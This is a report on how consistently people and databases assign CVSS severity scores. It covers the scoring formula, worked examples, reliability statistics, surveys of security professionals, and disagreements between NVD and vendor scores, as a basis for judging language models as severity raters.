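# How reliable language models are as judges of security severity and design soundness

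## What severity scores and design judgements measure, and what makes them reliable

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to break its security. Security teams learn of more vulnerabilities than they can fix at once, so they grade them by severity and fix the most severe first. The usual scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns the answers to a short list of graded questions about a flaw into a score from 0 to 10. People have done this grading since CVSS appeared in 2004, and language models, the text-generating programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do some of it too. Teams also ask these models the looser question of whether a system's design is secure.

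How accurate models seem at rating severity depends partly on the scores they are compared with. Experts disagree about severity, and public databases list conflicting scores for the same flaw, so a model whose score differs from a published one is not necessarily wrong.

### Who scores a vulnerability, and why the score matters

A publicly known vulnerability normally has a CVE record, which contains an identifier, such as CVE-2020-13145, and a short description. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) issue these records. Many CNAs are the vendors of the affected software, and they often add their own CVSS score. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). According to eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026), the NVD supplements CVE records with scores,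 details of the affected products and links to patches, which security teams use to decide what to repair first.

Bug bounty platforms, which pay outside researchers for finding flaws, are another source of scores. On one of them, Huntr, the vendor and the researcher agree on the CVSS ratings while they examine the report, according to *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026). Rewards typically grow with severity, so the researcher has a financial interest in a higher rating.

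Until April 2026, the NVD added its own severity score to almost every record, even where a CNA had already supplied one. NIST (2026) then announced that it would no longer routinely do this, because submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025. MeriTalk's *NIST Changing CVE Enrichment for Vulnerability Database* reports that NIST now gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and to software that is critical or that the federal government uses. For many new vulnerabilities, the only official score will therefore come from the CNA, which may well be the company that wrote the flawed code.

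Some rules depend directly on the severity score. Merchants who process credit cards must show that none of their systems has a vulnerability scoring 4.0 or more, a requirement that FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) traces to 2007. Elsewhere, scores affect which flaws engineers fix first, so an inflated score draws them away from something worse, and a score that is too low can leave a dangerous flaw open for months.

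### The eight metrics and the formula

FIRST, a US non-profit that supports computer-security response teams, owns CVSS and publishes its rules. Version 3.1, from June 2019, has eight base metrics. A rater picks one value for each metric, and each value has a fixed weight, except the values for Scope.

| Metric | What the rater decides | Values and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | From how far away an attacker can strike | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
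| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 (with Scope Changed: Low 0.68, High 0.5) |
| User Interaction (UI) | Whether somebody besides the attacker has to do something | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the harm reaches components under a different security authority | Unchanged or Changed; selects the equation |
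| Confidentiality (C) | How much protected information leaks | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Integrity (I) | How much data the attacker can alter | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Availability (A) | How far the attacker can put the component out of service | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

The list of chosen values is the vector, which analysts write in shorthand: AV:N/AC:L and so on. From there the rest is arithmetic. The three impact weights combine first:

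ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

One High impact gives an ISS of 0.56, two give 0.81 and three give 0.91, so each further kind of damage adds less than the one before. The ISS then feeds an impact figure, and Scope decides which equation applies:

Impact (Scope Unchanged) = 6.42 × ISS

Impact (Scope Changed) = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)^15

The remaining four metrics multiply together:

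Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The base score is the sum of Impact and Exploitability, multiplied by 1.08 if Scope is Changed. The result is capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. A flaw with no impact scores 0. Scores from 9.0 to 10 are Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 High, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 0.1 to 3.9 Low, and 0 None.

The scores are a little less precise than they look. The metrics allow 2,592 different vectors, which share 101 possible scores. To set the weights, FIRST's working group sorted real vulnerabilities into severity levels by judgement, and then, with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche, adjusted the formula until it roughly reproduced that sorting. The group accepted deviations of half a point. In FIRST's own example, a combination that the group considered High may score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3, a range that includes the top of Medium and the bottom of Critical.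 Two analysts can therefore disagree over a tenth of a point, which is a smaller difference than the scale was designed to measure.

Most of the room for disagreement is in the earlier step of choosing the values. A recurring difficulty is deciding how far to follow a chain of consequences. FIRST gives the example of a web server that discloses the administrator's password to anyone who sends it a crafted request. An attacker with that password might log in and take over the machine, but the analyst does not know that the attacker can reach a login prompt. The analyst should therefore count only the loss of confidentiality, which gives a score of 7.5. A rater who assumes the attacker can log in and marks all three impacts High gets 9.8.

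### One flaw, four scores

Stored cross-site scripting is one of the most common kinds of web vulnerability. For example, a web forum might accept comments from anyone and display them without checking for code. If an attacker posts a comment that contains a script, the forum stores it, and the browser of every later visitor runs it.

Six of the metrics are fairly easy to score here. The attack comes over the network (AV:N), works every time (AC:L) and needs no account (PR:N). The script can read and change some of what the visitor sees on the site, but it does not take the site down (C:L/I:L/A:N). Reasonable people disagree on how to score the other two.

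*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) notes that one could argue for scoring the attack's user interaction as None, because the victim only has to open a page, as every visitor does anyway, and no one has to trick them into it. FIRST's published examples score it as Required, because the victim still has to navigate to the page.

Raters must also decide whether the scope changes, since the flaw is in the forum's software but the harm occurs in the visitor's browser. FIRST treats the browser as a separate security domain and counts cross-site scripting as a Scope change. A rater who thinks of the forum and its pages as one system will choose Unchanged. Professionals disagree on both metrics.

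The ISS is 1 − 0.78 × 0.78 × 1 = 0.3916, which gives an impact of 2.514 with Scope Unchanged and 2.727 with Scope Changed. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.835 if the attack requires user interaction. If it doesn't, the last factor is 0.85 and exploitability is 3.887.

| | Scope Unchanged | Scope Changed |
|---|---|---|
| User Interaction Required | 5.349, rounds up to 5.4 (Medium) | 6.007, rounds up to 6.1 (Medium) |
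| User Interaction None | 6.401, rounds up to 6.5 (Medium) | 7.143, rounds up to 7.2 (High) |

Everyone in this dispute understands the flaw, but the two readings together raise its score from 5.4, in the middle of Medium, to 7.2, which is High. FIRST's guidance gives a score of 6.1.

The table also shows that checking only the severity level can hide a rater's errors. A rater who departs from FIRST on both metrics gets 6.5, which is still Medium, so the check would count two wrong readings as a correct answer. Exact scores can mislead too. If the forum required an account to post (PR:L), the official reading of the other metrics would give 5.4, the same score as the top-left cell, even though the two vectors describe the flaw differently. The better studies therefore compare vectors as well as scores.

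### Severity, risk and version 4.0

A base score describes how severe a flaw is in itself, assuming a reasonable worst case. Risk also depends on how likely an attack is, whether attackers can reach the system, and what its owner could lose. A Medium flaw on a hospital's public login page may therefore pose more risk than a Critical one on a machine in a locked room with no network connection. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." FIRST added similar wording to version 3.1 because people were using the base score where they needed a full risk assessment.

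CVSS has optional metrics that close part of the gap. Temporal metrics adjust the score for facts that change over time, such as whether attack code or a patch exists, and environmental metrics adjust it for one organisation's set-up. Suppose the cross-site scripting flaw scores 7.2, nobody has published code to exploit it, and the vendor has issued a fix. The temporal weights are 0.91 and 0.95, which lower the score to 6.3. But the NVD supplies only base metrics, so most people see the unadjusted score.

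Version 4.0, released in November 2023, dropped Scope. Raters now score harm to the vulnerable system and harm to any "subsequent" system separately, and the number of base metrics rises to eleven. User Interaction gained a middle value, Passive, and FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) lists most stored cross-site scripting under it. That should settle one of the two disputes above. The other remains in a new form, because raters still have to decide where one system ends and the next begins. In *Subsequent system impact/changed scope in CVSS calculation for security advisories*, a thread on the forum of the wiki software XWiki, a contributor asks whether running code on the host server crosses a boundary, since XWiki already lets some users do so.

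Version 4.0 also dropped the scoring equation. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) describes how the working group sorted about 15 million possible vectors into 270 sets, asked experts to compare the sets in pairs by severity, and ranked them with the method used to rank chess players. Five members of the group then marked where Medium, High and Critical should begin, and the group averaged their choices. The levels are therefore sensible conventions, but a flaw just below a boundary is not different in kind from one just above it. Most research on scoring by people and by models still uses version 3.1.

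### What "reliable" can mean

Accuracy is the share of cases in which a rater gives the reference label, which is the published or agreed rating treated as correct. A model that gives 60 of 100 flaws the same severity level as the NVD does has an accuracy of 60%.

Any errors in the answer key also affect that figure. When a vendor withholds details, NVD analysts assume the worst, and a record with no details gets a 10.0. Feng and colleagues instead interpret the CVSS specification to mean that assessors should treat missing information as unknown and score what the evidence supports. A model that correctly follows one policy could therefore be marked wrong under the other. One report in their study is scored 8.1 on Huntr and 3.5 in the NVD.

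Agreement does without an answer key. It is the extent to which different raters give the same rating to the same case. If two analysts each score 50 flaws and match on 35, their raw agreement is 70%. Whether that is impressive depends on how often they would match by luck. Suppose two raters sort 100 flaws into "High or above" and "lower", match on 70 of them, and each put 80 in the upper group. Two people who handed out the labels at random in those proportions would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a common correction, measures how much of the remaining distance the raters covered:

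kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.70 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.06, which means the raters agreed barely more than they would by chance. If each rater had put 50 flaws in each group, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 70% raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.4.

Wunder and colleagues use Finn's coefficient, which is related to kappa and compares the spread of the raters' answers with the spread that random answers would produce. Verbal labels for agreement are not directly comparable between these statistics. In their paper, "moderate" agreement means a Finn's coefficient above 0.6, but a kappa above 0.4.

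Accuracy needs a similar correction, and the simplest is to compare it with a majority-class baseline, the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. In the set of 240 bug reports that Feng and colleagues assembled, 94 are Medium, so always answering "Medium" is right 39% of the time. A model with 50% accuracy on that set beats the baseline by eleven percentage points. With 240 reports, an accuracy near 50% also has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, so small differences between models may be noise.

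Neither figure shows how far off the wrong answers are, or in which direction. Researchers often report correlation, which measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. If four flaws have reference scores of 3.0, 5.0, 6.5 and 7.5, and a rater gives them 4.5, 6.5, 8.0 and 9.0, the correlation is a perfect 1.0, even though three of the four have moved up a level and the first has crossed the card-payment threshold. The average signed error, which lets overestimates and underestimates cancel, is +1.5, showing that the rater scores too high. The average absolute error is also 1.5, but it would be the same for a rater who was 1.5 too high half the time and 1.5 too low the other half, so both numbers are needed to tell directional error from scatter.

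Feng and colleagues argue that directional error is the worse of the two for triage, because systematic inflation "silently reorders the remediation queue". That is true when the inflation is uneven. If every score rises by the same amount, the order stays the same, but some scores can cross fixed cut-offs they should have stayed below.

Consistency is whether the same person or model gives the same rating when the question is repeated or reworded. A model that scores 20 flaws twice and repeats its severity level on 14 is 70% consistent. To test people's consistency, Wunder and colleagues asked 59 of their participants to rescore the same vulnerabilities nine months later. Consistency guarantees little by itself, since a program that gives every flaw a 9.8 is perfectly consistent.

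Calibration is how closely a model's ratings, or its stated confidence, match how often it is right. If a model rates 50 flaws High and later checks confirm 30 of them as High or above, its High ratings are right 60% of the time. A team that knows this rate can allow for it. A model that reports 90% confidence on each of 100 ratings and gets 70 right is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

A judge is robust to framing if it gives the same rating when the evidence stays the same but its surroundings change, such as the reporter's reputation, the wording of the task or a colleague's earlier verdict. To measure this, a researcher might submit 40 plain reports, then submit them again with a line crediting a famous security team. If 12 ratings change, 11 of them upwards, the line probably had an effect. But the researcher also has to submit the plain versions twice to see how many ratings change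 without the added line. If five do, some of the 12 changes are ordinary inconsistency.

### Verdicts on designs

Severity raters score a flaw that somebody has already found, while design reviewers have to decide whether a plan has any serious flaws.

Suppose the forum's developers propose to store comments exactly as users type them and to neutralise any scripts when a page displays them. One reviewer passes the design because every page template in the plan does this correctly. Another rejects it because a single careless template next year would expose visitors to every script that attackers have posted. The reviewers agree on the facts but differ on how much future carelessness the design should survive, and they have no list of eight metrics to expose that difference and no formula to turn it into a number. A threat model, which is a structured account of what could go wrong, who could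 cause it and what guards against it, can partly make up for this by recording the reviewers' assumptions so that others can dispute them.

Approval is also harder to support than criticism. Feng and colleagues argue that one plausible route to serious harm justifies a high severity score, whereas a low score requires that no worse route exists, which a report rarely establishes. Calling a design sound makes the same sort of claim about every route through a system that nobody has built yet. A safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, has to support the same sort of claim.

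Some cases fall between the two tasks, because raters are making a design judgement but have only a severity scale to record it on. For example, websites can set a flag, HTTPOnly, that stops scripts from reading a visitor's login cookie. Leaving it off does no harm by itself, but it makes a cross-site scripting attack more useful to the attacker. Under the CVSS rules, a weakness that does no damage should be rated None, but experienced raters told Wunder and colleagues that in practice such weaknesses get a very broad range of scores.

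Designs seldom come with an answer key, so researchers have to make one, for instance by planting known flaws in some designs and leaving others alone. They can then measure recall, which is the share of flawed designs that the judge flags, and the false positive rate, which is the share of sound designs that it flags by mistake. If a judge flags 6 of 8 flawed designs and 4 of 12 sound ones, its recall is 75% and its false positive rate is 33%. Recall alone is not evidence of skill, because a judge that objects to every design reaches 100% on both measures. Planted flaws test only for mistakes that somebody thought to plant. Without an answer key, researchers can still measure whether judges agree with each other, whether they give the same answer when asked again, and whether irrelevant framing sways them, but not whether they are right.

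## How consistently security professionals score the same vulnerability

Security professionals who read the same description of a flaw often assign it different severity levels. Wunder and colleagues asked 196 people who were using CVSS at work to score four vulnerabilities each. The answer counts, released in *CVSS – Main Survey – Results* (2023), imply a 41% chance that two randomly chosen participants would pick the same severity level, averaged over the survey's eight cases.

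### The survey and its answer key

The researchers talked to three people with years of scoring experience, then had 18 more try out candidate cases. They kept common types of flaw with metrics that these raters found hard to settle, so a random sample of vulnerabilities would probably have produced less disagreement. Three of the types topped a 2022 ranking of the most dangerous software weaknesses.

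Each participant received one of two sets of four cases. The table shows how many participants' answers led to each severity level, next to the published score. The published scores come from FIRST for Acrobat and Chrome and from the NVD for the rest.

| Case | Published score | None or Low | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflected cross-site scripting: a crafted link runs a script in the victim's browser | 6.1 (Medium) | 6 | 49 | 31 | 11 |
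| Stored cross-site scripting: an uploaded image carries the script | 5.4 (Medium) | 4 | 44 | 37 | 12 |
| SQL injection: a logged-in administrator can slip commands to the database | 7.2 (High) | 0 | 25 | 52 | 20 |
| Banner disclosure: a server reveals its software version | 5.3 (Medium) | 15 | 68 | 11 | 3 |
| Adobe Acrobat: a crafted PDF runs the attacker's code | 7.8 (High) | 2 | 25 | 65 | 7 |
| Google Chrome: a crafted image inside a PDF does the same | 8.8 (High) | 5 | 21 | 64 | 9 |
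| Man in the middle: banking apps do not check whether they are talking to the real server | 7.4 (High) | 4 | 44 | 41 | 10 |
| Missing HTTPOnly flag: scripts can read a login cookie | 6.1 (Medium) | 25 | 46 | 26 | 2 |

Participants matched the published severity level in 429 of 784 ratings, or 55%. They rated above it 179 times and below it 176 times, so as a group they favored neither higher nor lower ratings, but this balance did not hold for every vulnerability. Half of them rated stored cross-site scripting above the NVD's level, and almost half rated the banking-app flaw below it.

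People's confidence in their score was a poor guide to whether it matched the published severity level. Of the 97 people who scored the SQL injection flaw, 73 agreed that they were fully confident in their score, but only 52 scored it High, the published level. At least 21 of the confident people therefore chose a different level.

To study errors more closely, Wunder and colleagues graded answers for Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope, because the right answer for these metrics depends relatively little on knowing the product. They took the correct values from similar cases in FIRST's published examples, which include the Acrobat and Chrome flaws themselves. They did not grade the server banner or the missing cookie flag, since it is debatable whether either is a vulnerability. "Correct" here means that an answer follows FIRST's rules, and nobody checked the values against real attacks.

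That left five graded answers per person. In the first set, all five questions had two options, so random guessing would get 2.5 right on average. The professionals averaged 2.8. In the second set, which included Attack Vector with its four options, they averaged 3.2.

The survey's participants worked alone from a few sentences of text, and 58 of the 97 who scored the stored cross-site scripting flaw disagreed that they knew what the affected software does. At work they would usually know more and have help, since the median participant reported that three people take part in a scoring. Teams may therefore well do better than the participants did in the survey.

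### Scope and User Interaction

Wunder and colleagues examined Scope in five cases. In each case, between 35% and 39% of participants chose Changed and the rest chose Unchanged. Finn's coefficient, which is 0 for random answers and 1 for full agreement, was between 0.04 and 0.08.

The split between Changed and Unchanged hardly varied across the five flaws, even though the correct answer did. Under FIRST's rules, the two cross-site scripting flaws change scope, and the SQL injection, Acrobat and Chrome flaws do not. If participants had been applying those rules, far more of them would have chosen Changed for the cross-site scripting flaws. The majority chose Unchanged for all five, so it was right about three and wrong about two. A majority vote would not have corrected those two errors, because a larger panel drawn from the same population would be even more likely to make them.

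Participants' Scope ratings did vary somewhat with the flaw, however. For the three flaws where the researchers did not analyse Scope, only 14% to 24% of them chose Changed. All three mainly leak information, so people may be choosing Changed when a flaw sounds far-reaching, regardless of where FIRST draws the boundary. Their comments suggest many never understood the metric. One wrote that "if you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses", and another had never recorded a scope change because it seemed almost unachievable.

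User Interaction was a narrower problem. For reflected cross-site scripting, where the victim has to click the attacker's link, 73 of 97 people chose Required, with a Finn's coefficient of 0.25. For stored cross-site scripting, where the victim only has to visit the page, 57 of the same 97 chose Required, and the coefficient fell to 0.02. FIRST scores both as Required in its examples.

*CVSS – Follow-up Survey* (2023) later asked 59 of the participants which metrics often cause problems and discussions. Of these, 39 named Scope, but only 16 named User Interaction. Colleagues can evidently interpret a metric in opposite ways without considering it a problem.

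### Attack Vector, and how the statistic can mislead

In both the Acrobat and Chrome flaws, the victim opens a malicious PDF and the attacker's code runs. FIRST nevertheless scores Chrome as Network and Acrobat as Local, because a browser fetches and processes the file over the network itself, whereas Acrobat opens a file that another program, such as an email client, has already received. About 70% of participants chose Network for Chrome and about 60% chose Local for Acrobat, so the majority matched FIRST's score for each flaw. The coefficients were still low, at 0.33 and 0.21. FIRST also splits its guidance on this point between two documents.

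In the man-in-the-middle case, 66 of 99 people chose Network, 29 chose Adjacent and 4 chose Local. That is no more united than Chrome's split of 70 to 29, but its coefficient is 0.75, which counts as moderate agreement. The explanation is in how the statistic treats distance:

Finn's coefficient = 1 − (variance of the answers) / (variance of random answers)

Calculating a variance requires numbers, so Network counts as 1, Adjacent as 2, Local as 3 and Physical as 4. Random answers on that scale have a variance of 1.25. The Chrome dissenters chose Local, two steps from Network, which gives a variance of 0.84 and a coefficient of 1 − 0.84/1.25 = 0.33. Most man-in-the-middle dissenters chose Adjacent, only one step from Network. Variance squares the distances, so it falls to 0.32 and the coefficient rises to 0.75. If those 29 people had chosen Local instead, the coefficient would have been 0.28.

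The coefficient assumes that the steps between attack vector values are equally large, but the CVSS weights put Adjacent much closer to Local than to Network. The man-in-the-middle flaw has the better coefficient, but changing its published vector from Network to Adjacent lowers the score from 7.4 to 6.8, which is a drop from High to Medium. Changing the Chrome flaw from Network to Local lowers the score from 8.8 to 7.8, which is still High.

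Comparing coefficients between metrics is also risky, because the number of options affects the coefficient. Chrome's 70–29 split scored 0.33, but would have scored 0.16 if participants had only two options to choose from. The higher score includes credit for avoiding the two options that nobody picked. Scope has only two options, so its scores include no such credit.

### Disagreement on the other metrics

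Answers on the remaining five metrics were not much better, although the researchers did not grade them. Ratings of Attack Complexity for the Acrobat flaw split 51 to 48 between Low and High. FIRST rates it Low, and choosing High instead lowers the score from 7.8 to 7.0. For stored cross-site scripting, 46 people rated the loss of confidentiality High, 42 Low and 9 None.

Some of this inconsistency comes from missing context. In 67 comments, participants said they could not judge the impact metrics properly without knowing more about the system. Many also don't score the reasonable worst case, as FIRST asks. When Wunder and colleagues asked what they usually do, 121 of the 196 said they score a realistic scenario, and only 65 said they score the reasonable worst case.

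The missing cookie flag produced the widest range of levels, and two randomly chosen participants would have agreed on its level only 32% of the time. Seven people followed the CVSS rules and rated it None, while 28 rated it High or Critical. Commenting on this and another borderline case, one participant admitted to arbitrarily choosing a Physical attack vector to force the score down to Low.

The formula itself seems to be less of a problem. Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) compared the version 3 formula with the opinions of the experts who maintain CVSS and found an average gap of about 0.13 points. This comparison does not measure whether two analysts will enter the same values into the formula.

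### The same people nine months later

To test whether people who disagree with each other are still consistent with their own earlier scores, Wunder and colleagues contacted the 115 participants who had agreed to further contact, and 59 took part again. Each scored two vulnerabilities from the first survey, mixed with two new ones to make the repeats less obvious. This seems to have worked, since only 7 of the 31 people asked about a case they had scored before recognised it.

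| Repeated case | Same level | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored cross-site scripting | 19 | 5 | 8 |
| Banner disclosure | 21 | 5 | 6 |
| Adobe Acrobat | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Missing HTTPOnly flag | 12 | 8 | 7 |

The headline result is that 68% of participants changed at least one of their two severity levels (29 people changed one, 11 changed both and 19 changed neither). Individual ratings changed less often, in 51 of 118 repeats (43%). The share of people is higher because each person had two chances to change. If each rating independently had a 57% chance of staying the same, about 32% of people (0.57 × 0.57) would repeat both levels, and the other 68% would change at least one.

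The 43% is the better figure to compare with a language model's consistency on repeated questions. Of the changes, 27 were upward and 24 downward, so participants had not simply become stricter or more lenient.

On the same four cases, two different people from the main survey would have agreed about 42% of the time, compared with 57% for one person scoring on two occasions. Stable differences between people therefore explain some of the disagreement, but much of it would remain if one analyst scored all of a company's vulnerabilities.

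Some of the changes may have been improvements. In the main survey, 38 of 97 people correctly marked stored cross-site scripting as a Scope change, and in the follow-up 21 of 32 did. The volunteers who came back may have been more knowledgeable to begin with, or some may have learned the rule in the meantime, but we can't tell from the published totals.

### Who scores correctly

Wunder and colleagues asked participants seven questions about situations that FIRST's documents settle. Those who answered more of them correctly also did better on the graded metrics, as did those who said they use the documents while scoring. The average participant got only 3.2 of the seven questions right. Only around a quarter use the official documents during an assessment, and about 30% have never read them.

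Neither years of experience with CVSS nor participants' own estimates of how well they knew the documents made a detectable difference. Attending a FIRST training course had no detectable effect either, but only 12 or 13 of the 196 participants had taken either of the two courses, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

Together, these factors explain about 12% of the variation in participants' results, or 6.5% after a correction for the number of factors. Some of the rest must be noise, since five answers are too few to rank people precisely. The researchers also used the same data to select promising factors and to test them, which tends to make the selected factors look stronger than they are. People who look up the rules may also be more careful in general, so measuring how much the documents themselves contribute would require an experiment that gives them to some raters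 and withholds them from others.

Still, 169 of the 196 survey participants agreed that scores differ depending on who calculates them, and 146 agreed that CVSS is useful for managing vulnerabilities.

### Students, professionals and randomly chosen flaws

*Measuring the accuracy of software vulnerability assessments* (Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues, 2020) tested whether security knowledge makes people better at scoring vulnerabilities. The participants were 35 computer science students with no security training, 19 students specialising in security, and 19 security professionals with a median of six years' experience. None had scored with CVSS version 3 before. After an introductory seminar, they had 90 minutes to score 30 vulnerabilities from short descriptions. The answer key came from the FIRST working group that maintains CVSS. The study excluded the Scope metric because the working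 group itself was debating how to identify its value correctly.

Both groups with security knowledge, the professionals and the security students, were more accurate than the computer science students. The professionals' odds of an error were 28% to 66% lower, depending on the metric. Overall, the professionals were no more accurate than the security students, but they did better on User Interaction, where practical experience of what users see and click may have helped.

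One of the vulnerabilities was a flaw in a Windows fax program that lets an attacker run code when somebody opens a crafted file. Allodi and colleagues show the answers of one randomly chosen person from each group. The computer science student got all seven metrics wrong and reported being confident. The security student and the professional each made one mistake. With Scope Unchanged, the working group's vector gives 7.8, while the participants' vectors give 5.0, 7.3 and 8.4. Even one wrong metric can shift a score by half a point or more.

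On some metrics, participants were wrong in 30% to 60% of cases, depending on the group. Allodi and colleagues find this less worrying because most errors were only one step on the scale and the resulting severity scores were only marginally off. *Contextual CVSS Scoring Accounting for Vulnerability Batches* (Miranda and colleagues, 2025) similarly cites the experiment as a sign that experts and non-experts typically agree well. That reading is fair for the overall scores, where errors on different metrics can cancel out, but less convincing for the vectors. User Interaction and Attack Complexity have only two values, so every error on them is one step, and the man-in-the-middle case shows that one step can change the severity level. The experiment also omits the metric that caused the most trouble in the later survey.

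The two studies measured different kinds of experience, which may be why their findings seem to contradict each other. Wunder and colleagues counted years with CVSS. Allodi and colleagues counted years in security, and found that professionals with more years made fewer errors on two of the seven metrics, User Interaction and Privileges Required. That finding rests on the 13 professionals who filled in a questionnaire about their background. Knowing about attack techniques went with fewer errors on two other metrics, Attack Vector and Attack Complexity. This evidence is too weak to justify choosing raters by seniority.

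As Wunder and colleagues report, Holm and Afridi (2015) asked 384 people to score ten vulnerabilities each under CVSS version 2, seven of them drawn at random from the NVD rather than hand-picked. The participants' severity levels differed from the NVD's in 38% of ratings, compared with 45% in the later survey, but matches are easier under version 2 because it has only three severity levels, while version 3.1 has five. Ordinary vulnerabilities therefore probably cause somewhat less disagreement than the eight cases above, but disagreement about them is not rare.

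### Would a different scheme help?

All three experiments used older versions of CVSS. Version 4.0 changes Scope and User Interaction in ways that address two of the disputes the experiments uncovered. It also splits Attack Complexity in two by adding a metric for Attack Requirements, according to Assured's *CVSS 4.0 Released*. The more precise questions should help raters who know the definitions. They will do less for the many raters who don't read the definitions, and who now have more metrics to disagree on.

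The Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) leads the analyst through a decision tree to a recommended action instead of a score, such as patching immediately or waiting for routine maintenance. Two analysts can disagree about a branch and still reach the same action. If they reach different ones, one organisation might patch tonight and the other next month. Microsoft's DREAD scheme had raters grade a threat on five qualities, including its potential damage and how easily an attacker could discover it. According to *TRACE* (Beyer, 2026), DREAD was abandoned because those grades were subjective.

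## How far published severity records disagree

Researchers who test language models on severity usually mark the answers against a public database, most often the NVD. Many vulnerabilities have two scores there, one from the NVD's analysts and one from the CNA that issued the record. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026) collected 191,009 CVSS 3.1 assessments published up to January 2025, 118,887 from the NVD and 72,122 from CNAs. The NVD and a CNA had both scored 44,180 of the vulnerabilities, and their base scores differed in 61% of the 43,997 included in the statistical analysis.

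Nobody controlled what these raters knew. A vendor may have details that it never published, so some of the disagreement reflects differences in information rather than error. Some of the agreement also isn't independent, because whoever scores second can look at the first score.

### Counting the differences

Zhang and colleagues compare two vectors by counting the metrics on which they differ, from 0 to 8, and then take the median for each CNA. For 194 of 266 CNAs (73%), the median was at least 1, so the NVD disagreed on at least one metric in half or more of that CNA's records. This percentage counts a CNA with a handful of records the same as one with thousands. At the extremes, Oracle and the NVD differed on only five metric values across 335 records, while VulDB, which runs its own vulnerability database, differed from the NVD by a median of three metrics per record.

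Counting the metrics that differ can mislead because it treats every difference as equally serious. NIST publishes reports that compare a CNA's values with those of the NVD's analysts and give the analysts' reasons. The first case below is from *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for IBM Corporation as of 06/06/2026* (2026), and the second is from *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HackerOne as of 07/10/2026* (2026), which covers a bug bounty platform. The table lists only the metrics on which the two vectors differ, and the scores come from applying the CVSS formula to the full vectors.

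| Vulnerability | CNA's values and score | NVD's values and score |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-36220 (IBM) | Low privileges required; low integrity impact, no loss of confidentiality or availability: 4.3, Medium | No privileges required; all three impacts High: 9.8, Critical |
| CVE-2026-55110 (HackerOne) | High attack complexity; Scope Unchanged; all three impacts High: 7.5, High | Low attack complexity; Scope Changed; low confidentiality and integrity impacts, no loss of availability: 6.1, Medium |

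The HackerOne vectors differ on five metrics, but some of the differences raise the score and others lower it, so the scores end up 1.4 points apart. The IBM vectors differ on only four, all in the same direction, and the gap is 5.5 points.

Most of the IBM gap comes from missing information. The NVD's analyst rated all three impacts High because the record listed "no limiting factors" for any of them, following the NVD's policy of assuming the worst. But analysts don't always do this. For CVE-2026-4788, IBM rated all three impacts High, and the NVD's analyst lowered integrity and availability to None because the record identified no such impacts. The two descriptions may well justify different treatment, but a model trained on these labels has to learn when missing information means High and when it means None.

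The IBM report covers 40 vulnerabilities. IBM and the NVD chose the same value for 81% of the individual metrics, but their whole vectors matched for only five vulnerabilities (12.5%). Two specialists in the same office can disagree about as often. *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General, 2026) describes a test in which three in-house security specialists divided up a random sample so that two of them scored each vulnerability. The two vectors matched for 8 of 69 vulnerabilities (12%). The Office of Inspector General also tried an AI model and found a similar level of inconsistency. NIST responded that its own analysts train for several months and that it double-checks every score.

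### Which metrics diverge most

Zhang and colleagues say severity records diverge mainly on Attack Complexity, User Interaction and the three impact metrics. They base this largely on regressions that relate disagreement to organisation type. Their raw counts for the 20 largest CNAs, totalled for this report, put the metrics in a different order.

| Metric | Share of 33,831 records where CNA and NVD differ | Share without VulDB |
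|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | 26% | 17% |
| Availability | 23% | 17% |
| Integrity | 22% | 17% |
| Privileges Required | 18% | 13% |
| Scope | 14% | 12% |
| Attack Complexity | 11% | 12% |
| User Interaction | 10% | 11% |
| Attack Vector | 5% | 5% |

Impact comes first on both lists. Scope causes much less trouble here than among the survey participants, probably because many ordinary vulnerabilities show no sign of harm crossing a security boundary.

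User Interaction ranks low overall, but 957 of the 3,277 disagreements about it come from one CNA, Wordfence, a security company that specialises in WordPress. Wordfence and the NVD differ on User Interaction in 45% of their 2,132 shared records, but on Attack Vector in only 2. Careless scoring would spread errors more evenly across the metrics, so the two organisations are probably applying different rules. For CVE-2023-7063, they disagree only on User Interaction, and that alone changes the severity level.

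### Identical descriptions, different scores

An organisation's scores can also conflict with each other. Zhang and colleagues grouped vulnerabilities that had identical descriptions and checked whether each organisation had given every vulnerability in a group the same vector. Microsoft's vectors varied within 207 of the 291 groups (71%), and the NVD's varied within 160 (55%). In one example, two vulnerabilities with the same description have four different vectors between them, with severity levels ranging from Medium to Critical.

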